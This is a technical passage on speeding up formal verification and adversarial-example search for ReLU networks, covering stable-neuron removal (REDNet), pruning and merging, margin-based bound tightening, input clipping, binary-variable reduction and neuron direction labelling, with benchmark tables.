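If a neuron is always on, the next layer can use its pre-activation directly. Suppose b1 had been unstable, so that h3 was still needed. Since h3 = x1 + x2 + 3, the program could write b1 = h1 + h2 − x1 − x2 − 4 and delete h3. But b1 would then have a skip connection, meaning that it takes values directly from the inputs and bypasses the first layer. A MILP can include skip connections because its equations can contain any variables, but some verifiers require each layer to take its inputs only from the layer before it.

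Two special cases need no skip connection. If every neuron in a layer is always on, the program can multiply together the weight matrices before and after the layer and drop the layer. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) call this folding in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, and expect it to happen only when the set of inputs is very small. They also merge always-on neurons whose weights are linearly dependent. For example, if the inputs of the example network stay within 0.3 of (0.6, 0.6), then a1 lies between 0.6 and 1.8 and is always on. Since a3 = a1 + 3, h3 = h1 + 3. The program can delete h3 and simplify b1 to h2 − 4.

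*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) describes REDNet, a method for the general case. Suppose that a layer has k always-on neurons and the next layer has n neurons. Together, the always-on neurons contribute one number to each neuron in the next layer, and this number is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. So n new neurons can replace all k. REDNet finds the new neurons' weights by multiplying the matrix of the always-on neurons' outgoing weights by the matrix of their incoming weights.

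The replacement neurons also have ReLUs, so their pre-activations must not be negative for any input in the box. REDNet computes bounds on these pre-activations, adds a constant where necessary, and subtracts it again in the next layer. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, three always-on neurons feed two outputs. One of the combined sums is x1 − x2 + 1, which can fall to −1 when both inputs range from −1 to 1. REDNet therefore computes x1 − x2 + 2 and subtracts 1 in the next layer.

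The exchange is worthwhile only if n is smaller than k. REDNet starts with the last hidden layer, because the output layer after it may have only ten neurons, then works back towards the input. Each layer keeps its unstable neurons and gains one replacement for each neuron left in the next layer. Early layers shrink less because they need a replacement for every unstable neuron in the layers after them.

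*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) contains a variant that keeps the replacements non-negative without needing a box. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so a weighted sum of them is also non-negative if all the weights are. The method adds enough to the combined weights to make them non-negative, and uses one extra neuron to compute the added part so that the next layer can subtract it. This requires n + 1 neurons instead of n.

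All replacement neurons are stable, so REDNet does not change the number of unstable neurons. A verifier that already treats stable neurons as linear still has the same number of on/off patterns to consider. The verifier saves time because each bound and each linear program involves fewer neurons.

### How much REDNet saves

Zhong and colleagues tested REDNet on 12 image classifiers and 359 problems, using CROWN to find the stable neurons. On average, the reduced networks had 10.6 times fewer ReLU neurons than the originals, and in the best case 95 times fewer. The reduction took between 0.14 and 3.5 seconds. Using α-CROWN instead took 6 to 22 times as long and, in all but one case, made the reduced networks smaller by only about 3% or less.

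The table shows five of the classifiers. The last two columns give α,β-CROWN's average solving time on the problems that it finished with both networks. α,β-CROWN is the branch-and-bound verifier that won the verification competitions of 2021 and 2022.

| Classifier | ReLU neurons | After reduction | Time on original | Time on reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1,536 | 992 | 100.5 s | 89.8 s |
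| Digits, convolutional | 48,064 | 3,251 | 43.3 s | 26.2 s |
| Colour images, 10 classes, convolutional | 6,244 | 567 | 13.5 s | 11.8 s |
| Colour images, 10 classes, residual | 11,364 | 4,655 | 40.2 s | 30.0 s |
| Colour images, 100 classes, residual | 286,820 | 7,207 | 14.3 s | 5.7 s |

The speedup is much smaller than the reduction in size. Over all 12 networks, α,β-CROWN became 1.52 times as fast on average and proved 346 properties within 300 seconds each, up from 335. The speedup is limited partly because α,β-CROWN's bounds depend only weakly on the number of hidden neurons. Its rule for choosing which neuron to split also depends on the network's structure, so it may search the reduced network in a different order, which can make the search faster or slower.

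PRIMA, an incomplete verifier, benefited more. The computation needed for its bounds grows with the cube of the layer width, and it also solves linear programs or MILPs for individual neurons. With preprocessing, it ran 1.99 times as fast on average and proved 98 properties instead of 61. But 22 of the 37 additional proofs came from three networks on which it had previously crashed or timed out on every problem.

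Zhong and colleagues report that VeriNet, a complete verifier, proved 25.9% more properties after preprocessing, 102 instead of 81. But 18 of the 21 additional proofs were for two convolutional networks that VeriNet could not read in their original form. On the other six networks it proved three more properties, and it ran 1.65 times as fast.

VeriNet could read the reduced networks because REDNet rewrites each convolution as a fully connected layer before removing neurons. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, and deleting individual neurons breaks this pattern. REDNet also removes the skip connections of residual networks. To carry a value past a ReLU, it adds a constant that keeps the value positive and subtracts the constant afterwards. The result is a plain stack of layers in a standard file format. However, some verifiers compute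 convolutions faster than fully connected layers, which reduces the gain from removing neurons. REDNet also cannot handle a layer that multiplies the outputs of two other layers.

These speed-ups apply to proofs. Zhong and colleagues excluded problems with known adversarial examples, so their experiments do not measure how much sooner a search on the reduced network would find one.

The reduction is exact only up to rounding error, because the reduced network adds up its numbers in a different order. In one case in the *Weight-Space Programming* paper, the two networks' scores differed by about 0.00003. An adversarial example whose margin is that small may therefore fail on the original network, so every candidate is worth checking there.

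### Neurons that are stable for every input

REDNet builds a new network for every box. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam looked instead for neurons that are stable over the whole input domain, where every pixel can take any value from 0 to 1. Removing these neurons produces a smaller network that can be used for every later search and can also replace the original in deployment.

Far fewer neurons are stable in this sense. Serra and colleagues trained digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 25, 50 or 100 neurons, 31 networks for each setting. Networks trained in the ordinary way had no stable neurons, but some appeared when training included ℓ1 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. With 100 neurons per layer and a light penalty, the program removed about 30 of the 200 neurons, and these networks were slightly more accurate than those trained without the penalty (98.14%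 against 98.00%). With a penalty five times as strong, it removed about 62, but accuracy fell to 97.14%.

In the networks with the stronger penalty, another 93 neurons were always on, but the program removed none of them because their weights were not linearly dependent. REDNet's method could have replaced the about 58 always-on neurons in the second layer with ten, one for each output the layer fed.

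Far more neurons are fixed when the search covers only inputs close to a single image. Tjeng and colleagues examined a classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and found that an average of only 121 were unstable when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. Robust training had made its neurons more likely to be stable, but Zhong and colleagues also reduced networks trained without it, including a digit classifier that went from 5,704 neurons to 2,211.

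A reduction for a few chosen boxes lies between these extremes. In the example network, a1 is always on and a2 is unstable within 0.3 of (0.6, 0.6), while a1 is unstable and a2 is always on within 0.3 of (0.6, −0.6). A reduced network that is valid for both boxes has to keep both neurons as unstable. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about reusing parts of proofs. A stored result that covers several problems must allow for every neuron that is unstable in any of them. The paper finds that reuse is unlikely to save any time when few neurons are stable in all the problems at once.

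Finding the neurons that are stable everywhere is also slow. In the 2020 experiments, it took about seven minutes for a network with two layers of 100 neurons, because the program solved separate MILPs for each neuron. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with a single MILP. The method relies on the fact that a neuron is easier to prove unstable than stable, because proving it unstable takes only two inputs, one that turns the neuron on and one that turns it off.

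The program first runs the training images through the network and rules out every neuron that is on for some images and off for others. The MILP then looks for an input that puts as many of the remaining neurons as possible into a state they have not yet shown. The program rules those out as well and lets the solver continue. Once the solver proves that no such input exists, all the remaining neurons are stable. The median speed-up over the earlier method was 83-fold on digit classifiers and 183-fold on classifiers of small colour images. The program could remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from sufficiently large digit classifiers when the regularisation did not reduce accuracy. However, the method depends on a MILP over the whole network, and Serra and colleagues say it does not work for very large networks.

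### Removing rival classes that cannot win

Bounds on the output layer can eliminate classes from the search. If the highest possible score of one class is no more than the lowest possible score of another, the first can never outscore the second. Tjeng and colleagues remove all such classes before the main search. This is safe even if the second class is also incorrect. If the first class outscores the correct class on some input, the second class does too, so the search will find that input when it checks the second class.

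Progressive tightening works here too: the program stops tightening the bounds on a class as soon as that class can no longer win.

For the classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, the bounds eliminated an average of 6.57 of the nine rival classes and left 121 neurons unstable. For a second classifier with the same architecture but different training, they eliminated only 3.14 and left 546 neurons unstable. The second classifier took 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 seconds for the first. We can't tell from these figures how much of the difference in time came from the remaining rival classes and how much from the unstable neurons. For a third network, the bounds eliminated no classes.

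Comparing the ranges of two scores can fail to show that a rival class never wins. Suppose the correct class scores 3 + h and a rival scores 1 + h, where h lies between 0 and 3. The ranges, 3 to 6 and 1 to 4, overlap, but the margin between the scores is always 2. Bounding the margin directly, for example by back-substitution, avoids this problem because the two h terms cancel. If the margin's lower bound is zero or more, the program can drop the rival.

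### Merging neurons and pruning weights

Many neurons are neither stable nor exact copies of others but have little effect on the margin. Removing them as well makes the network smaller, but the margin is then only approximate.

Some methods keep track of the error that removing neurons introduces. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, merge neurons whose outputs stay within a narrow range around the same value. Suppose three neurons have outputs between 0.9 and 1.1, and connect to the next neuron with weights 2, −1 and 1. Together they contribute between 1.6 and 2.4, so the method deletes all three and adds this interval to the next neuron's bias. An always-off ReLU is the special case in which the interval is zero. The method also works for activation functions that level off at both ends, such as the sigmoid. In image classifiers,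 it can merge neurons for neighbouring pixels, which often have similar values.

The reduced network of Ladner and Althoff is a relaxation, because the interval contains every value that the deleted neurons could have contributed. Proofs therefore carry over to the original network, but an adversarial example found in the reduced network may not work on the original. If it doesn't, the program can restore some of the merged neurons and try again. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) shows that this refinement never loosens the result, provided that the program makes no new merges. If it chooses new groups from scratch, the result may get looser in places. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) sets an adjustable limit on the error per removed neuron and then removes as many neurons in each layer as the limit allows.

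With a bound on the total error, both safety proofs and adversarial examples can carry over from the reduced network to the original. Suppose that no class score of the reduced network differs from the original by more than τ anywhere in the box. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) shows that the margin then differs by at most 2τ, since one score may be too high by τ and the other too low by τ. If the reduced margin stays above 2τ throughout the box, the original network is safe there. Any input where the reduced margin is below −2τ is an adversarial example for the original. Margins between these values are inconclusive, but a single candidate can be checked by running the original network once.

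Ordinary pruning, which sets small weights to zero, comes with no error bound. In the example network, if we delete the connection from h2 to b2, the margin becomes 2.5 − ReLU(h1 + 1). At (1, 0.6) this is −0.1, but the true margin is 0.3, so pruning has created a false adversarial example. If we delete the connection from h1 instead, the margin never falls below 1.5, and the real adversarial example at (1, 1) disappears. Both connections have weights of size 1, so we can't predict these errors from the size of the weights.

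Pruning can still speed up a search for adversarial examples if every candidate is checked on the original network. Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, run a MILP solver on the pruned network and test each feasible solution it finds on the original. The search stops if the original network misclassifies the input; otherwise, the solver continues with the pruned network. A search that ends without success does not show whether the original network has adversarial examples.

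Pham and colleagues tried this on 160 problems with small image classifiers of two or four hidden layers, and limited the sum of all pixel changes instead of each change separately. The best version removed the individual weights with the smallest absolute values, and was faster than searching the original network on most problems. It worked especially well without the retraining that usually follows pruning. Retraining makes the pruned network more accurate, but the search only needs adversarial examples that also fool the original network, and retraining may make the two networks less similar.

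Agreement on typical inputs is weak evidence that a simplified network is accurate enough for an adversarial search. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shifts the biases of almost stable neurons until they are stable and merges neurons that switch on and off together on sample data. In its example, the outputs of the original and reduced networks agree with an R² of 0.998. Serra and colleagues also tried treating every neuron that never changed state on the training images as stable. Only about 1% of these neurons were unstable on the test images. But an adversarial search looks for the worst input in the box, and such a neuron may change state there. If the program wrongly assumes that a neuron is always on, the error is the neuron's outgoing weight times the amount by which its pre-activation falls below zero. This error can be large even if it occurs on very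 few images.

The situation is simpler if people will use the pruned network itself. Tjeng and colleagues set 80% of the first-layer weights and 25% of the second-layer weights of a digit classifier to zero. The test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the share of images that timed out fell from 16% to 3%. These results apply only to the pruned network, not the original. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) also verifies the compressed network itself, but uses an earlier proof for the original to save work. It extracts the smallest combinations of neuron on/off states that led to a contradiction in the original network, and checks whether each is still contradictory after compression. If it is, the verifier can skip every branch that contains it.

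## Using the wanted misclassification to remove more variables

The bounds and reductions described so far hold for every input in the perturbation box, including inputs that the network classifies correctly. A search for adversarial examples needs only inputs with a negative margin, so a program can add the condition g < 0 before it computes any bounds. This condition narrows the ranges and leaves more neurons with only one possible state.

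In the reduced example network, the margin is g = 2.5 − ReLU(b2), where b2 = h1 − h2 + 1, and the neurons a1, a2 and b2 are unstable. Requiring g to be negative forces b2 and a1 to be on. If g is negative, ReLU(b2) exceeds 2.5, so b2 is on and h1 − h2 exceeds 1.5. Since h2 is never negative, h1 also exceeds 1.5, so a1 is on.

With both neurons on, the margin becomes g = 1.5 − x1 − x2 + h2. Only h2 still comes from an unstable neuron, and it needs no binary variable because minimizing g also pushes h2 as low as possible. The constraints h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ x1 − x2 are enough, since the lowest value they allow is exactly max(0, x1 − x2). The problem is now a linear program, and its minimum is still −0.5 at (1, 1). The original encoding had five binary variables. Ordinary bounds reduced them to three, and the condition on the margin removed the rest.

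The neurons a1 and b2 are not stable, since both are off at some inputs in the box, but the condition implies that they are on at every adversarial input. Because the condition excludes no adversarial example, a verifier can also use it in proofs. If no input satisfies all the constraints, the network is safe against that rival class. In the example network, for instance, if each input may move by at most 0.7, then x1 + x2 is at most 1.4, which contradicts the requirement that h1 exceed 1.5.

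The disadvantage is that each rival class needs its own set of these bounds.

### Propagating the condition backwards

The condition on the margin has to be propagated from the output back towards the input, the reverse of ordinary bounding. We can do this with interval arithmetic by solving each equation for one of its terms. Since h1 = b2 + h2 − 1, and b2 is at least 2.5, h1 is at least 1.5. Similarly, h2 = h1 + 1 − b2 is at most 0.5, although its ordinary upper bound is 2.

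This works well in the example because only two neurons feed b2. Grimstad and Andersson show why it is much weaker in wide layers. Narrowing a layer's inputs always narrows its output range, but narrowing the output range narrows an input's range only if the other inputs can't make up the difference. With n inputs of equal weight and range, the output range has to shrink by more than a fraction 1 − 1/n before any input's range changes. For two inputs this threshold is 50%, and the condition on b2 removes 87.5% of its range, but for 100 inputs the threshold is 99%.

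Grimstad and Andersson also measured the effect on ten random networks with hidden layers of 20, 20 and 10 neurons. They compared the neurons' bounds when the output could be anywhere between −1 and 1, which excluded nothing, with their bounds when the output had to be exactly 0. Requiring an output of 0 reduced the average width of the neurons' ranges by only 1.4% with linear programs, but by 24% with MILPs that kept the binary variables of every layer.

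Those MILPs are slow, but they can reduce the total time. In the oil-field model, two of the networks have to produce a fixed pressure. With shallow networks, MILPs that ignored this condition took 19 seconds to compute bounds, and the solver then took 2,383 seconds to find the optimal plan. MILPs that used the condition took 613 seconds, but the solver then took only 20 seconds. However, a negative margin is a looser condition than a fixed output and may leave a large part of the range.

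Back-substitution can also take the condition into account. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) does this with an extra multiplier γ ≥ 0. To find a lower bound on h1 among inputs where b2 is at least 2.5, the method adds γ(2.5 − b2) to h1 and bounds the sum. The added term is never positive for these inputs, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on h1. With γ = 0, the bound is only 0, but with γ = 1, the sum is h1 + 2.5 − (h1 − h2 + 1) = 1.5 + h2, which is at least 1.5.

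One pass through the layers is no longer enough, because the bounds on a neuron now depend on later layers, whose bounds depend on that neuron. The program therefore has to tighten the bounds repeatedly.

*Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) alternates forward and backward passes to check whether users of a computing cluster can get a job scheduled earlier by exaggerating its size. The scheduling decisions are made by a neural network that has 140 layers when written out in full. The program first computes ordinary bounds with DeepPoly. It then adds the unwanted outcome as a condition on the output and works backwards, solving two linear programs per neuron. The next forward pass uses the resulting narrower ranges, and the cycle repeats.

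If the two directions give non-overlapping ranges for a neuron, the unwanted outcome is impossible, and no search is needed to prove it. In one small example, a neuron lies between −0.1 and 1 for all allowed inputs, but would have to be at most −1.5 for the unwanted outcome to occur.

Wu and colleagues compared this method with a single forward pass. In both cases, a MILP solver handled the problems that the bounds did not settle. With a limit of one hour per problem, the backward pass let them solve 77% more five-job problems, but only 8% more ten-job problems, where the networks were about twice as large. Repeating the passes until the bounds stopped improving solved just five more problems and raised the average time on the ten-job problems from 206 to 324 seconds.

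Grimstad and Andersson found almost no benefit from linear programs, but they measured the average width of the neurons' ranges after one round. A contradiction at a single neuron is enough for a proof, even if most ranges barely change.

### Cutting away parts of the input box

A program can also apply the condition directly to the inputs. Back-substitution gives a linear function of the inputs that is a lower bound on the margin. Verifiers normally take the minimum of this function over the box and discard the function. Clip-and-Verify (Zhou et al.) keeps the function. The margin is positive wherever the function is, so the search can ignore that part of the box.

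For the reduced example network, back-substitution gives g ≥ 0.25 − 0.375(x1 + x2) if the lower line for h2 has slope 0. An adversarial example therefore needs x1 + x2 > 2/3. Since neither input can exceed 1, both must be above −1/3, which shrinks the box to 44% of its original area. Bounds computed on this smaller box give a stricter condition, which raises the lower limit on each input to about 0.26 and shows that a1 and b2 are on. A third round raises the limit to 0.5, leaving one sixteenth of the original area.

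Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. For each input value, the program sets all the others to whichever ends of their ranges make the condition easiest to satisfy, then solves for the remaining value. This gives the smallest box that contains every input satisfying the condition, and it takes only a few arithmetic operations per input value. The program then evaluates the stored linear bounds of all the neurons on the new box. On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per branch, compared with 10 seconds for a new round of back-substitution.

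A box only roughly describes the remaining inputs. After the first round in the example, the box still contains (−1/3, −1/3), where a1 is −2/3, so a1 counts as unstable even though the condition x1 + x2 > 2/3 implies that it is on. Complete clipping uses the condition itself to bound a neuron.

To do this, the program adds a multiple β of the condition to the neuron's linear bound, as with γ above. For any fixed β, the minimum over the box is easy to calculate. This minimum is piecewise linear in β, with a bend wherever the coefficient of an input changes sign. The program sorts these bends and finds the best β exactly. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, a round of this took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, compared with 2.47 seconds for a general linear-programming solver that they stopped after ten iterations. The average errors were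 similar.

Branching decisions add more inequalities on the inputs. If the search fixes a neuron as on, its pre-activation must be at least zero, so the linear upper bound on it must be too. These inequalities accumulate as the search fixes more neurons. When no input in the current box satisfies all of them, the search can discard the branch.

The table shows how clipping affected three sets of problems from the verification competitions. In these tests, the verifier α,β-CROWN split the input box instead of the neurons. Each entry gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the properties the verifier proved.

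| Problems | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | With complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control systems (lsnc) | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Collision avoidance (acasxu) | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always leaves the fewest subproblems, but each one takes longer. On the control systems, it removed 96% of the subproblems but saved only 27% of the time. On the computer systems, it removed few more subproblems than relaxed clipping did and took 80% longer in total than running without clipping. The number of proofs hardly changed on any of the three sets.

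Clipping helps more on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove that a controller keeps a simulated drone stable over a large range of positions and speeds. Without clipping, the verifier did not finish within three days. It took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. For an even larger range, the verifier succeeded only with complete clipping, which took 29 hours.

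These control problems have few inputs, while an image has hundreds or thousands. Grimstad and Andersson's calculation applies to images too, so a single condition on many pixels of similar weight rarely limits any one pixel. Complete clipping avoids this problem because it keeps the condition. Zhou and colleagues applied it to four sets of image classifiers, where the search splits neurons, and limited it to the neurons they expected to matter most. The verifier β-CROWN proved 351 properties with clipping and 334 without. The average time per proof fell by 34% on one set but rose by 10% on another.

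### When a ReLU needs no binary variable

In the example, the last binary variable disappeared because a lower h2 meant a lower margin. The same reasoning applies whenever a program minimises a quantity that rises with a ReLU output y. The constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z allow y to be too high but never too low. Making y too high can't lower the quantity, so the minimum is exact. Even if the solver stops early with y too high, the input it found is still useful, because the true margin there is even lower.

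If the quantity falls as y rises, these two constraints are not enough. The neuron also needs upper limits on y, and a binary variable to make them exact. Suppose the program dropped the binary variable for a1 in the same way, without first using the condition on the margin. The solver could then set h1 to 100 at the original input and report a margin of −98.5, although the true margin there is 1.5. When a program maximises the quantity instead of minimising it, the two constraints are enough only if the quantity falls as y rises.

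*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) uses this rule to reduce the number of binary variables in a MILP. It writes the ReLU as (z + |z|)/2, so a neuron needs a binary variable only if its absolute value does. The margin is a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer. Of the unstable neurons in that layer, only those with negative weights need binary variables when the program minimises the margin. When it maximises the margin, only those with positive weights do.

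Each unstable neuron in the last hidden layer therefore needs a binary variable in only one of the two problems. Xu, Zhang and Du get their saving of 50% by counting the lower and upper bounds together. A search for adversarial examples only minimises the margin, so it may save anything from none to all of the binary variables in that layer. In the reduced example network, the only neuron in the last hidden layer is b2, which has a weight of −1, so the rule saves nothing there.

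Xu, Zhang and Du also argue that networks are easiest to verify when positive and negative weights are equally common among the unstable neurons. With ten such neurons, five of each sign, the two problems have at most 2^5 + 2^5 = 64 patterns in total. If all ten weights have the same sign, there are 2^10 + 1 = 1,025. They have not tested whether balanced networks are easier to verify. For an adversarial search alone, ten positive weights would be better than a balanced set, since they would leave only one pattern.

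The rule is harder to apply to the middle layers, where a ReLU output appears in the equations of the next layer instead of in the quantity that the program minimises. The output may raise one neuron and lower another, so setting it too high might reduce the minimised quantity. In the original example network, h2 raises b1 but lowers b2.

According to Xu, Zhang and Du, no complete method can remove any more binary variables unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also quick to solve. This seems too strong, because a method that removed another tenth of the binary variables would still take exponential time in the worst case and so would not contradict P ≠ NP. Individual neurons in the middle layers can also be exceptions. In the reduced example network, h2 affects the margin only by lowering b2, so h2 needs no binary variable even while b2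 is unstable. To find such neurons in general, a program has to follow their effects through the whole network.

### Treating each layer as the last

Xu, Zhang and Du extend the saving to the middle layers in a different way. To bound a neuron in a middle layer, a program minimises and maximises its pre-activation. Later layers don't affect this calculation, so the layer just before the neuron becomes the last hidden layer, and the sign rule applies there. The verifier LayerABS does this for each layer in turn. With the tighter bounds, some neurons in later layers can be proved stable, so they need no binary variables.

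LayerABS has three stages, and moves to the next only if the current one gives no answer:

1. It bounds every neuron with DeepPoly, using no binary variables.
2. It encodes the last two layers exactly and keeps the linear bounds for the earlier ones.
3. It encodes all the layers exactly.

The first two stages use relaxations, so only the third can confirm an adversarial example.

Xu, Zhang and Du tested the encoding on its own before adding the stages. They used fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour images, with 100 images for each network and a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. Compared with a standard MILP, the sign rule reduced the average time on solved images by 10% to 34%, and the solver finished one to six more images per network. On seven hard cases with a limit of 20,000 seconds, it was faster every time, and in one of them it reduced the time from 15,168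 to 5,865 seconds.

Both encodings use symmetric bounds, which Tjeng and colleagues had found to slow the solver considerably. The comparison is fair, but it does not show how much the sign rule would save with separate bounds.

The next table compares LayerABS with other verifiers on six digit classifiers. The name 5×50 means five layers of 50 neurons. MIPVerify is the program of Tjeng and colleagues, and Marabou is a verifier based on logical constraint solving. Each entry gives the number of timeouts among 100 images, then the average time, with each timeout counted as 2,000 seconds.

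| Network | LayerABS | MIPVerify | Standard MILP | Marabou | β-CROWN (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×50 | 13 (396 s) | 20 (600 s) | 19 (587 s) | 48 (1,004 s) | 53 (1,047 s) |
| 5×80 | 17 (449 s) | 30 (807 s) | 24 (736 s) | 54 (1,159 s) | 51 (1,046 s) |
| 6×100 | 17 (440 s) | 34 (925 s) | 38 (1,086 s) | 58 (1,214 s) | 49 (990 s) |
| 9×100 | 16 (459 s) | 33 (964 s) | 48 (1,255 s) | 69 (1,385 s) | 55 (1,111 s) |
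| 10×80 | 10 (282 s) | 23 (675 s) | 27 (841 s) | 55 (1,103 s) | 42 (845 s) |
| 9×200 | 25 (777 s) | 47 (1,199 s) | 79 (1,791 s) | 60 (1,203 s) | 41 (830 s) |

LayerABS had the fewest timeouts on every network, but on the largest, its average time was only 6% below β-CROWN's. The networks were also small, with at most 1,800 neurons.

Most of LayerABS's advantage over MIPVerify comes from the three stages, not the sign rule. Xu, Zhang and Du also ran LayerABS with the standard encoding. On the 6×100 network, it timed out on 17 images with either encoding, compared with 34 for MIPVerify. Across the six networks, the sign rule prevented at most two timeouts per network and reduced the average time by 3% to 9%. Excluding timeouts and images that DeepPoly had already settled, the reduction was 7% to 27%.

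LayerABS is also better at proving safety than at finding adversarial examples. On the 9×200 network, it proved 38 images safe in the first stage and 37 in the second. It timed out on the other 25 before reaching the stage that can find adversarial examples. Marabou found two adversarial examples on that network. Across all six networks, Marabou found 29 and LayerABS found 19, although Marabou timed out far more often.

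## Labelling neurons by the direction that favours misclassification

Whether a higher value at a middle-layer neuron helps or hinders misclassification depends on everything the neuron feeds into. A program can often work this out from the signs of the weights alone, in one pass from the output back to the inputs. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz introduced such a pass in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019, presented at the verification conference CAV in 2020) and used the resulting labels to merge similar neurons. Chauhan, Afzal and colleagues later used the labels to search for adversarial examples directly, in *Efficiently Finding Adversarial Examples with DNN Preprocessing* (2022).

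### From the output to the inputs

The program gives the rival class an increase label and the correct class a decrease label, then works backwards one layer at a time. A neuron gets an increase label if its positive weights lead only to increase neurons and its negative weights only to decrease neurons. It gets a decrease label if its positive weights lead only to decrease neurons and its negative weights only to increase neurons.

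A neuron that fits neither rule is mixed. The program replaces it with two copies that have the same bias and incoming weights. One copy keeps the outgoing connections that fit an increase label, and the other keeps those that fit a decrease label. Each outgoing connection belongs to exactly one copy, so the network still computes the same function. The number of hidden neurons at most doubles.

The last hidden layer needs no splitting if the program first combines the two scores into a margin, the correct class's score minus the rival's. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 3 to the rival class and 1 to the correct class. Raising its value by 1 lowers the margin by 2, so the neuron can be labelled "increase", although it would be mixed if the two weights were considered separately.

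The example network already has a single margin, g = 2.5 − ReLU(b2) + 4·ReLU(b1), so b2 gets an increase label and b1 a decrease label. In the first layer, h1 raises both b1 and b2, so it is mixed. Neuron h2 raises b1 and lowers b2, so it gets a decrease label, and h3 only lowers b1, so it gets an increase label. Both inputs feed h1 with positive weights, and the two copies of h1 have opposite labels, so both inputs are mixed.

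### Why the labels are correct

An increase label means that raising the neuron's value never raises the margin if the other neurons in its layer keep their values. A decrease label means the same for lowering the neuron's value. The labels for the two output classes follow from the definition of the margin.

Now suppose it holds for every neuron in one layer, and that we raise the output of an increase neuron in the layer before. Its positive weights raise the pre-activations of increase neurons, and its negative weights lower those of decrease neurons. The ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so each neuron's output moves in the same direction as its pre-activation or stays the same. If we make these changes one at a time, none of them raises the margin. The argument for a decrease neuron is the same with the directions reversed. Repeating the argument layer by layer extends the result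 to the whole network.

The margin may also stay the same when a later ReLU is off and blocks the change. Elboher and colleagues define the labels with a strict inequality, which fails in such cases, but their method needs only the non-strict inequality.

### Bounding before labelling

The labels depend on which neurons are left in the network. In the example, bounds show that b1 is always off. Once the program has deleted b1 and h3, h1 feeds only b2 and is no longer mixed.

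| | With b1 | After deleting b1 |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | decrease | deleted |
| b2 | increase | increase |
| h1 | mixed | increase |
| h2 | decrease | decrease |
| h3 | increase | deleted |
| x1 | mixed | mixed |
| x2 | mixed | increase |

Increasing input x2 now raises h1, which is an increase neuron, and lowers a2 and therefore h2, which is a decrease neuron. A higher x2 never raises the margin, so the search can set x2 to 1 without missing the lowest margin. Input x1 stays mixed because increasing it raises both h1 and h2.

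With x2 fixed at 1, a1 = x1 + 1 is never negative and a2 = x1 − 1 is never positive, so h1 = x1 + 1 and h2 = 0. A single label has therefore removed an input and all the remaining binary variables. The margin becomes 0.5 − x1, which is negative for every x1 above 0.5 and lowest at (1, 1).

The margin never rose with x2 in the original network either, because b1 is off throughout the box. The labelling pass didn't detect this because it uses only the signs of the weights and doesn't check which neurons can be on. A neuron can therefore get a mixed label even if increasing its value can't both raise and lower the margin.

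### How rare unmixed neurons are

In a large dense network, nearly every neuron outside the last hidden layer is mixed. Suppose a neuron feeds n labelled neurons, and each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. Each connection then fits an increase or a decrease label with equal probability. The neuron is unmixed only if all n connections fit the same label, which has probability 2·(1/2)^n = 2^(1−n). This is 1 in 2 for n = 2, 1 in 512 for n = 10, and about 1 in 560 trillion for n = 50.

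Mixed neurons also spread backwards. The two copies of a split neuron have the same incoming weights but opposite labels, so every neuron that feeds them is mixed as well. If all the weights are non-zero, one mixed neuron makes every neuron in every earlier layer mixed, including the inputs. A network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each would typically grow from 300 hidden neurons to 550, because the neurons in every hidden layer except the last would be split in two.

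This estimate suggests that bounding has to delete most of a layer before it helps much, although trained weights are not random and zero weights make labels easier to assign. If only five neurons remain in the next layer, a neuron has a 1 in 16 chance of being unmixed. Always-on neurons in the last hidden layer are less of an obstacle than unstable ones. Their effect on the margin is linear, so a program can combine the paths through them into a single weight for each neuron in the layer before.

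### Two copies with one value

If every input had a label, one run of the network would complete the search. The program would set each increase input to its upper limit and each decrease input to its lower limit, and no other point in the box would have a lower margin.

Splitting mixed inputs does not achieve this, because the two copies always carry the same value. Take the reduced example network with the original input (0.8, 0.5), and let each value move by at most 0.2. The copy of x1 that feeds h1 should be as high as possible (1), and the copy that feeds h2 as low as possible (0.6). With x2 = 0.7, this gives h1 = 1.7, h2 = 0 and a margin of −0.2. But x1 can't be both 1 and 0.6. The lowest margin for any real input in this box is 0.1, so the network is safe there.

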